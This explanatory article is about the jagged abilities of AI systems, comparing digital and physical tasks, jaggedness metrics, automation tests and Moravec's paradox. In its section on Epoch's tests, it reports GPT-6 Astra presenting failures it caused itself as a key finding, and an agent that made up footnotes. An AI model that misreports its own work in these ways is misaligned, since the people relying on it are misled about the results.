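# Jagged AI capabilities: does skill at digital tasks carry over to the physical world?

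## What does it mean to call an AI system's abilities jagged?

AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that look no harder. Researchers call this jaggedness. The widest gap has been between digital tasks, whose inputs, actions and results all exist on a computer, and physical tasks, which succeed only if objects or bodies in the world end up in the right state.

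OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows both sides of that gap. It is a language model, a neural network trained first to predict text, and now usually images too, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. In September 2026 it was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules) made of small unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported a score of 99.9% in the more favourable of two set-ups, and on 96% of the levels the model needed fewer actions than the median human. At about the same time, the robotics company XDOF had the model control a two-armed robot through 16 tasks with real objects, and it succeeded 19.6% of the time, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026)). One task was to spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 valid attempts.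 In November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, spread out the shirt and raised the overall success rate to 41.2%, more than double the earlier rate, but it still failed more than half the time.

An AI system's abilities are jagged when its performance relative to people varies widely across tasks that people find about equally hard. A system that is much better than people at everything, by the same margin, is not jagged, and neither is one that is much worse by the same margin. Multiplying two-digit numbers better than it proves theorems doesn't make a system jagged either, since people also find theorems harder. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives a shorter definition, describing jaggedness as pronounced strengths and weaknesses, relative to humans, that depend on the task.

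### Where the word came from

The image of a jagged edge comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. It describes a boundary between the tasks AI does easily and those it can't do. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that seem similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides. The observation that AI abilities are uneven goes back at least to 1988, when Hans Moravec remarked that reasoning was easier for machines than perception.

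Ten months later, on 25 July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted "jagged intelligence" as his own term for models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail at silly ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, which he had co-written, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before. O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange and concludes that the paper probably inspired the coinage.

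The paper reports a field experiment on people using GPT-4, then the leading model. The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, measured how well each performed unaided, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to write prompts. One task was a product-innovation exercise that involved generating ideas, analysing a market and writing persuasive text. The other was a brand strategy case in which the right answer depended on reconciling a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes.

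Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that, on the innovation exercise, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher in quality. The weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%. On the brand case, consultants did worse with GPT-4. Those without AI answered correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had the prompting overview. GPT-4 handled the numbers properly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants followed its answer. It is less clear why the overview made things worse, but it may have raised people's trust in the tool.

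The experiment is too old to show what current models can do. It also tested people with an assistant rather than the model alone, and only one task lay outside the frontier, so the results don't show how jagged the frontier was or how much work lay beyond it. They do show that professionals doing something close to their ordinary work lost up to 24 percentage points of accuracy because nothing warned them that they had crossed the frontier.

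### Putting a number on it

To say how jagged a system is, someone first has to draw up a capability profile, which is the system's performance on each of a stated set of tasks, next to a human reference. A group at Google DeepMind has proposed the arithmetic. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take the model's score x on a task, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

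z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 puts the model level with the average person, and a z of 2 puts it two standard deviations above. Dividing by σ gives all the tasks a common human scale. Ten extra points mean a lot on a test where everyone scores alike and little on one where scores scatter. Morris and colleagues then cap z at some limit, for instance 3 in either direction, because models outscore people so heavily on certain tasks that one of them could swamp the rest. Their jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values over all N tasks, where z̄ is the average of those values:

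J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

J is 0 when the model stands equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

Their worked example compares two Google models from 2025 on two tasks. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest with a top mark of 15, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, so z = −1.02. Together these give a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores on the same tasks were 2.29 and 0.47, for a J of 0.91. The newer model was less jagged mostly because it improved on the puzzles.

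Two tasks can't characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. Because scores are capped, J doesn't change when a model improves further on tasks where it has already reached the ceiling. A model could pull further ahead of people at mathematics while its skill at handling a towel stayed the same, and J would not rise.

Coey, writing in May 2026, saw the opposite trend to the one in the Gemini example. Best-case performance kept rising while worst-case performance stayed well below human level, so the gap between them grew. The two claims hardly conflict, because J covers a fixed list of tasks, while the worst case is the minimum over everything anyone has thought to try, and people are good at thinking of new tests. Coey warns that if a system is very jagged, its average performance will be far beyond human level by the time its worst performance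 matches a person's, so anyone who waits for the worst case to catch up will be late to notice how capable the system has become.

### What the verdict depends on

How well a profile describes an AI system's abilities depends on which tasks it includes. In early 2026, the best method on RLBench, a robotics benchmark in a controlled simulation, succeeded 89.4% of the time. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 realistic household activities, the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. An accurate article about robots could have led with either figure at the time, though both are now dated. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index, as reported in eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

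The result also depends on which people the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues distinguish average adults from experts, but their own example mixes the two: the mathematics reference is a group of contest entrants, whom they treat as experts, while the puzzle reference is an ordinary human average. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME, so compared with them Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach the cap of 3, and J would rise from 1.50 to about 2 without any change in the model. For robots, the standard also depends on what the person may use. Someone who folds a shirt by hand sets a much higher standard than someone who folds it by steering the same robot with the same commands. The comparison with bare hands matters to a buyer, but a researcher needs the comparison with the person steering the robot to find out how much of the failure lies in the model rather than in the grippers.

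The scale used to measure ability also matters. In an invented example, a system reconciles accounts and folds laundry. A person succeeds at both every time and earns $30 an hour. The system gets the accounts right every time, in half an hour, for $15 of computing. It folds a basket properly in 40% of attempts, each of which takes 20 minutes on a robot that costs $3 an hour to run. It keeps trying until it succeeds, which takes 2.5 attempts on average.

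| Invented figures | Accounts: person | Accounts: system | Folding: person | Folding: system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Time to a finished job | 60 min | 30 min | 10 min | 50 min |
| Cost of a finished job | $30 | $15 | $5 | $2.50 |

This system is jagged when measured by success rate and even more so by time, since it is twice as fast as the person at one job and five times slower at the other. It isn't jagged at all by cost, since it costs half as much as the person for both jobs, but this assumes that failures do no harm. If every failed attempt at folding ruins $5 worth of clothing, the average of 1.5 failures before a success adds $7.50 to the cost of folding, which makes it twice what the person charges.

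A real robot can also look capable on one measure and less capable on another. The French startup Gobano Robotics claims a 99.5% success rate for a robot that folded towels through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, but the robot reached only 68% of a human worker's throughput, as DeGeurin reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* (2026). Measures of progress can differ too. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, covers the three months to late November 2026. In that time, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on five benchmarks, while Playground's index of relative capability rose more than ninefold. In its February 2026 assessment of robots, the research group Epoch AI judged reliability, speed, cost and the ability to cope with new places and objects separately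 for each task, so it did not have to choose a single measure.

A profile of an AI system's abilities describes a model together with its set-up, which for a robot includes the arms. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The same model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it selects.

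In practice, which tasks a system does badly can matter more than how badly it does them on average. Coey treats a job as a chain of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one task done badly spoils the whole result. If a manager can easily give each task to whichever of person and machine does it better, the machine's weaknesses stop mattering and a very jagged system is worth a good deal. If the tasks can't be separated, it may be worth little. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung wrote in October that no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Unlike most homes, an industrial laundry has already split that process into separate stations, so a robot that only folds towels can be useful there.

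### Unevenness, unpredictability and brittleness

"Jagged" often implies two criticisms besides unevenness, and a system can deserve any of the three without the others. A pocket calculator is extremely uneven, because it does long division better than anyone but can do almost nothing else. This troubles nobody, because everyone knows where its ability stops.

The consultants' problem was that they couldn't predict whether GPT-4 would be good at the case in front of them. Among people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this inference doesn't hold for AI. A system's abilities can be even and still unpredictable, for example if it succeeds on 70% of attempts at every task and nothing distinguishes the attempts that fail.

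Brittleness is failure after a small change to a task that the system could otherwise do. The Yale Review's example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190 whatever the size of the fruit. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details than on the originals. Those models are old now, and the result is little evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, but researchers can still test for brittleness by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score holds. An average success rate on a fixed set-up can't reveal brittleness. Gobano's 99.5% comes from white towels in one laundry, so it doesn't show how the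 robot would handle a fitted sheet.

### Aren't people jagged too?

Human ability is also uneven. Almost everyone can find a light switch in the dark, but very few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. Human ability looks even only because we use it as the standard for judging other abilities. If GPT-6 Astra were the standard, people would look jagged, because they waste moves in an unfamiliar game but are remarkably good at handling T-shirts.

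Morris and colleagues accept most of this objection. They call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept, grant that even the average abilities of many people have peaks and valleys, and count a model as smooth if its peaks and valleys fall where people's do. So the objection does rule out the common use of jaggedness as evidence that something is wrong with a machine, or that a properly built mind would be equally good at everything, because no such mind exists for comparison.

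The mismatch with people still has consequences, because people designed job descriptions, exams and safety rules around the human pattern of abilities. An employer can safely assume that someone who can prove theorems can also fold a towel, but the assumption fails with a model. Coey makes a similar point about safety, that people are jagged relative to each other but AI may be jagged in an alien way that institutions are not ready for. Some facts don't depend on a comparison with people, such as whether a shirt ends up spread out on the table. The same is true of whether training on digital tasks causes a system to get better at physical ones.

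### How a language model comes to move a robot

A language model only produces output such as text, so it needs other software to act. In a coding agent, the model works in a loop, writing a program, running it, reading the results and deciding what to write next. In a robot, a policy, usually a neural network, turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Some policies handle locomotion, which means moving the robot's own body, as in walking or keeping balance. Others handle manipulation, which means grasping, moving, fitting together or reshaping objects. Policies often learn from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely and the recordings become training examples. One important type of policy, the vision-language-action model (VLA), is a vision-and-language model trained further on recorded robot movements.

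How well a language model can control a robot depends heavily on the control interface, meaning the level at which it gives commands. At the lowest level, the model sets motor forces or joint positions itself. At a higher level, it writes programs that move the arm, and at the highest, it instructs another policy that controls the movement. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested language models on humanoid and four-legged robots. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks by supervising a pretrained controller.

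Much of the testing happens in simulation, where software computes how the robot and nearby objects would move. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice episodes per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Simulated robots cost less than real ones and can't damage anything, but a policy that works in a simulated kitchen often does worse in a real one. Roboticists call this drop in performance the simulation gap.

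Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training or skill on another kind. Roboticists also use the word for carrying a skill to a new room or to a robot with a different body. Fung points out that this is already hard, because a humanoid reaching across a table has to keep its balance and a fixed arm doesn't. Transfer from digital to physical tasks is a bigger claim, and two scores that rise together don't establish it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months and did twice as well with XDOF's robot. Better general reasoning, sharper vision or robot data that OpenAI added to the training might have caused the improvement. To tell these apart, someone would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in how much digital work they were trained on, then test both with the same robot. Outside researchers can try this with models whose weights are public,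 but only OpenAI can do it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

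## How uneven are current models on work done entirely on a computer?

Large gaps in ability remain even when no robot is involved. The strongest language models of late 2026 solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, but they also produce office work that an employer would send back for corrections.

Current models are strongest at mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The written version of one AI proof, about Yang–Mills theory (the mathematics behind the nuclear forces), is 1,147 pages long. A second version is in Lean, a language that lets a computer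 check every step, and Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed it.

### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI spent the autumn testing whether models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch scored each attempt by the share of items it met on a rubric, which listed what Epoch would expect if an employee had done the task. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be content to hand the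 task over to the model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Newer models came out in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models then tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

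Some of the mistakes would embarrass a junior researcher. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to read, even after studying many examples of Epoch's house style. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings in their own results.

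An 82% score doesn't mean that Epoch could do without 82% of the labour. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have picked up the easier rubric items, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October submission if a person had handed it in. But the test is strict. People at Epoch get comments from colleagues before they publish, and a good employee's first draft might not score 100% either. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, luck could explain some of the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

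OpenAI found that its agents' success rates varied widely within a single job. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. This gap doesn't establish jaggedness by itself, because people may also find writing that software much harder than monitoring a run. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, so they probably kept back some that they thought hopeless.

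Models score much lower on longer and messier projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent in July 2026, running Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2026), consists of multi-week office projects with thousands of source files such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. In June, Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test spanning 11 fields from chip design to law,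 on which the best model scored 12%.

These low scores are weaker evidence of jaggedness than they look, because a benchmark can be hard for people too. A score of 12% on a collection of specialist problems might be higher than most specialists would get outside their own field. The Remote Labor Index is more informative because a professional has already finished each project, which shows that a person can do the work.

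The models also differ from one another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject and gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The weakness seems to persist in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank that model first overall but still call it bad at software engineering.

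Using one model to cover another's weaknesses works less well if both make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, from June, covers simulated business tasks such as airline support and bank administration. When models from different companies failed the same task, they made an identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Similar training could cause this, but so could an ambiguous instruction or a wrong answer key, which would affect every model in the same way.

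### Screens, charts and clocks

Until recently, the strangest failures were in visual tasks. Helen Toner, of the policy research centre CSET, gave an example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She recalled that models from the year before answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines on a page crossed once or twice.

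AI agents were still weak at using a computer by sight in early 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February attempt to have agents move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, a tedious job that takes a person about two hours. One agent couldn't copy the whole text, so it scrolled down the page and read it screenshot by screenshot. Another moved the main text but made up the footnotes.

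Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. Epoch tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game in which players must click the right things on the screen for hours. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

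Current models still have trouble with images. On a chart-reading test by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Fable 5.1 46.2%. Earlier models were also known to misread clock faces. The chart scores don't show whether the newest models still do, because a developer can generate millions of clock faces with known times and train on them, which could teach a model to tell the time without making it better at reading charts.

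### Why some digital work comes so much more easily

One explanation is that language models learn first from text, and the web has many examples of code and worked mathematics. AI companies also have a financial reason to concentrate on code, which adds to the supply of examples. Epoch AI compares about 1.7 million US software engineering jobs, at a median salary of $133,000, with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000.

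But examples can't be the whole explanation, since the web holds far more ordinary prose than proofs. Models can also do well where examples are scarce. The web has nearly a decade of advice on Slay the Spire, but its sequel came out only this year. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison is rough, but a model that depended on remembered advice should have done badly on the sequel. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model worked out from the code of the keyboard's two companion apps how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, then produced six games.

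Automatic checking explains more of the unevenness. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps behind the successful attempts more likely. If the marks are reliable, developers can repeat this on an enormous scale without anyone reading the answers. Lean can mark proofs, and test suites can mark programs. Toner thinks this is why mathematics and coding have advanced so quickly. She contrasts them with business strategy, where years may pass before anyone knows what worked, and with planning a child's summer out of overlapping camps, friends and reviews. An ordinary adult can do either, but it would be hard to write a program that marks the result.

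Checks are also useful after training, while the model is working. A coding agent that gets an error message can try something else, but a cluttered chart produces no error message, so the agent has to detect the problem itself, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Mollick ran into the same weakness when he had Fable 5.2 recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Each time he complained, the model fixed the fault in minutes, but it had detected none of them unprompted.

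Two results don't fit this account neatly. OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing code that serves models, although an engineer can time and test such code. Perhaps passing the tests is a small part of that job, and the rest is fitting the code into a large, changing system. In mathematics, the December count found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might expect a higher share for AI, since a counterexample is usually quick to check. Proof checkers may be part of the reason, because they make a long proof almost as easy to check as a counterexample, though someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem.

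Missing context is another obstacle. A model works from its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. A program's source code is already text, so a user can paste it in. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. Little of what the colleague needs to know is written down. The job involves several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call them.

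The Epoch test is some evidence that documents alone don't close the gap, since the models started with roughly what a new employee gets. But unlike a new employee, they had no one to ask questions. In AA-Briefcase, the information is available but scattered over thousands of files, so the difficulty is finding and combining it.

Models sometimes leave out important information even when they have all the context they need. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a large tax break, but it didn't warn her that she would no longer meet the rule if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. The agent already had the date she moved out, and a good accountant would have mentioned the deadline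 without being asked.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest evidence about memory. It scored 62.7% with only its own notes and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. That 37-point gap depended on the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it retains. A player that loses the reasoning behind its earlier moves must work out parts of the game again, and each wasted action lowers the score.

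It isn't obvious which score to emphasise. The 99.9% is realistic for products that preserve reasoning between steps, as MindStudio, a vendor of AI tools, acknowledges. But OpenAI's launch chart set it beside scores that older models had earned under less favourable conditions, so the chart exaggerates the improvement between generations. Someone who had seen only the 62.7% might have concluded that the model was poor at exploring unfamiliar rules, when much of its difficulty came from forgetting its earlier reasoning.

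A better harness may not be enough for a model to succeed at a project that lasts weeks. ARC-AGI-3's games are small, while office work often requires following many instructions at once over a long period. Surge AI tests this separately, using tasks modelled on how employees follow company policy. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 52.3%, while Gemini 4 Argon, the leader at reading charts, scored 36.6%.

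### Will the weak spots fill in?

Toner argued in her talk that AI may keep getting better and also keep failing in important ways. Besides checking and context, she named two more causes that should persist. One is that some settings are hostile. Customers, hackers or enemy forces may try to trick a system that deals with them, whereas nobody tries to trick a scientist's research assistant. The other is that some work is physical. She allows that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive well before then. But she argues that abilities will arrive in some order, with gaps between them, and that some will be easy to copy 100,000 times while others are still hard to get working even once.

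Many people in AI instead expect each generation of models to overcome the weaknesses of the last. Toner describes two versions of this view. In one, companies will soon have a "drop-in remote worker" that can do whatever a human employee does from home, so they won't need to reorganise anything around its weaknesses. In the other, AI systems will take over AI research and then fix whatever they are still bad at. She says these people might be right.

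Much of the past year's evidence supports them. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release to 15.8%, although the Center for AI Safety also improved the software around the newer models, so the models account for only part of the gain. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October. Between Epoch's two autumn rounds, published less than a month apart, the score of Anthropic's best entrant rose from 65% to 82%. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test useful for longer, but it also hides progress, because models will always do badly on a benchmark made up only of tasks they still can't do.

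Other results support Toner's view. The weaknesses Epoch found in November, in judgement and in picking out what matters, are largely of the hard-to-mark kind she had described a year earlier. Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, likewise finds that the gaps have moved from simple errors to taste and judgement. Some releases also improve only some kinds of work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, but its success rate with XDOF's robot was twice as high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. The gains may have come where models were already strongest, or everyday tasks may simply have had little room left for improvement.

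AI is jagged at research too, which complicates the hope that automated research will even out its abilities. If agents are good at monitoring training runs but poor at designing informative experiments, they will speed up some parts of the work long before others, and people will remain the bottleneck in the rest. The slow parts are improving as well, so automated research could still even out AI's abilities, but this is more likely to happen through a series of uneven gains than all at once.

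On balance, it has been a mistake to treat any particular failure as permanent, but Toner's broader claim has held up in the year since she made it. One year is too short to show how long it will continue to hold. A better test would use a fixed list of tasks, including those already solved, and measure the spread in each new model's performance relative to people. The index proposed by Morris and colleagues would allow this.

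Such a list would also need to include work that isn't done on a computer. Mollick's definition of general intelligence covers most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and it explicitly excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people. Toner had already objected to definitions of this kind, arguing that expecting AI to automate cognitive tasks but not physical ones means expecting something very jagged from the start.

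## Are the things people find easy really hard for machines?

The expectation that machines will learn to reason before they learn physical skills is older than language models. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox, which people often shorten to a rule that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI, and vice versa.

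In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. His own university, Carnegie Mellon, later built chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

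His explanation was evolutionary. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection made the brain extremely good at both.
2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it.
3. People judge how difficult a task is by how much effort it costs them, and a task costs little effort when the brain is very good at it.
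4. Therefore abstract thought is less difficult in itself than seeing and moving, and only seems harder.

Moravec also tried to quantify the difference. He estimated from the retina's circuitry that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match the retina, which at the time took a leading supercomputer, and ten trillion to match the whole brain. He reckoned that an average computer of about 1990 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

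The premises support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. They suggest that people are exceptionally good at seeing and moving, so a machine must meet a very high standard to match them. They don't show how hard either skill is in itself, since natural selection is slow and might take a very long time to solve an easy problem too. The weaker conclusion is enough to account for jaggedness, which is always relative to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chess, arguing that humans in general are bad at it and that a champion is merely much better than most other humans.

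### What evolution could have passed on

Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argues that the genome is too small for this to be literally true. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If recording each connection's strength takes one byte, recording them all takes 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would give 750. On either figure, the genome could hold less than a hundred-thousandth of the information in the brain's connections.

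So people can't inherit the brain's connections one by one. Erdil concludes that they inherit the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and learn the rest during life.

If Erdil is right, engineers have to find a learning method as good as the brain's, or make up for a worse one with more data and computing, rather than reproduce the results of Moravec's billion years of evolution. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by age 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 had already been trained with more operations than that, and on far more data than a person receives, yet they were still worse than people at many things. The brain must therefore learn some things more efficiently.

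Moravec expected a skill to be hard for machines if it is old in evolutionary terms. Erdil adds that the skill must also have mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction. Age alone isn't enough, because basic communication is old and computers still exchange information far faster than people do. He suggests that communication didn't matter that much because an animal gains little from being good at it when others are bad at it.

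The genome argument doesn't rule out inherited skill. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* points out that spiders spin webs and whales swim soon after birth, even though a genome has room for only a small fraction of the information in a brain's wiring. A compact set of rules can evidently produce a large network that works without storing every connection, much as a short program can draw a complicated picture. Erdil's account may suit humans better than spiders, since a child needs about a year to start walking.

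Erdil also proposes predicting which tasks AI will master early by comparing the best people with the median person after equal training. A wide gap, as in mathematical research, suggests that evolution has done little to refine the skill, which should make it easier for AI. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and much of remote management before it automated the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He was right about mathematics and largely about software. But he had also cited the abundance of training data for software, so his success there is weak evidence for the evolutionary part of his account.

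### Did anyone check?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He says a fair test would involve sampling tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting the two against each other. Choosing the sample is difficult because AI researchers talk mostly about the tasks that interest them.

His argument uses a four-cell grid that sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both, and programmers solve thousands of such problems without drawing attention to them. Predicting stock prices is hard for both, so there has been almost no progress. Playing soccer is easy for people but hard for AI, which makes it an attractive research problem because people show that it can be done. Searching the web is hard for people but easy for AI, and companies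 invest heavily in it because it is useful.

Suppose there were 100 tasks, 25 in each cell. Knowing how hard a task was for people would then not help predict how hard it was for AI. But someone who looked only at the 50 tasks in the soccer and web-search cells would find that every task that was easy for people was hard for AI.

This argument is a good reason to drop the popular rule. It is a weaker objection to what Moravec wrote in 1988, which compared a few named skills and was accurate about them at the time. Researchers' tastes can explain why tasks that people do easily and machines do badly get so much attention, but not why so many of those tasks involve seeing, moving and handling things.

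The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database provides a broader sample, listing more than 19,000 tasks that people do in their jobs. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three language models score these tasks on four properties drawn from Erdil's essay: how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has a more efficient way of doing it. Management, science and engineering came out as the most open to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. But the models rated only descriptions of the tasks, and nobody measured whether an AI system could do them, so the index shows what the theory predicts without testing it. It also leaves out unpaid work such as doing one's own laundry.

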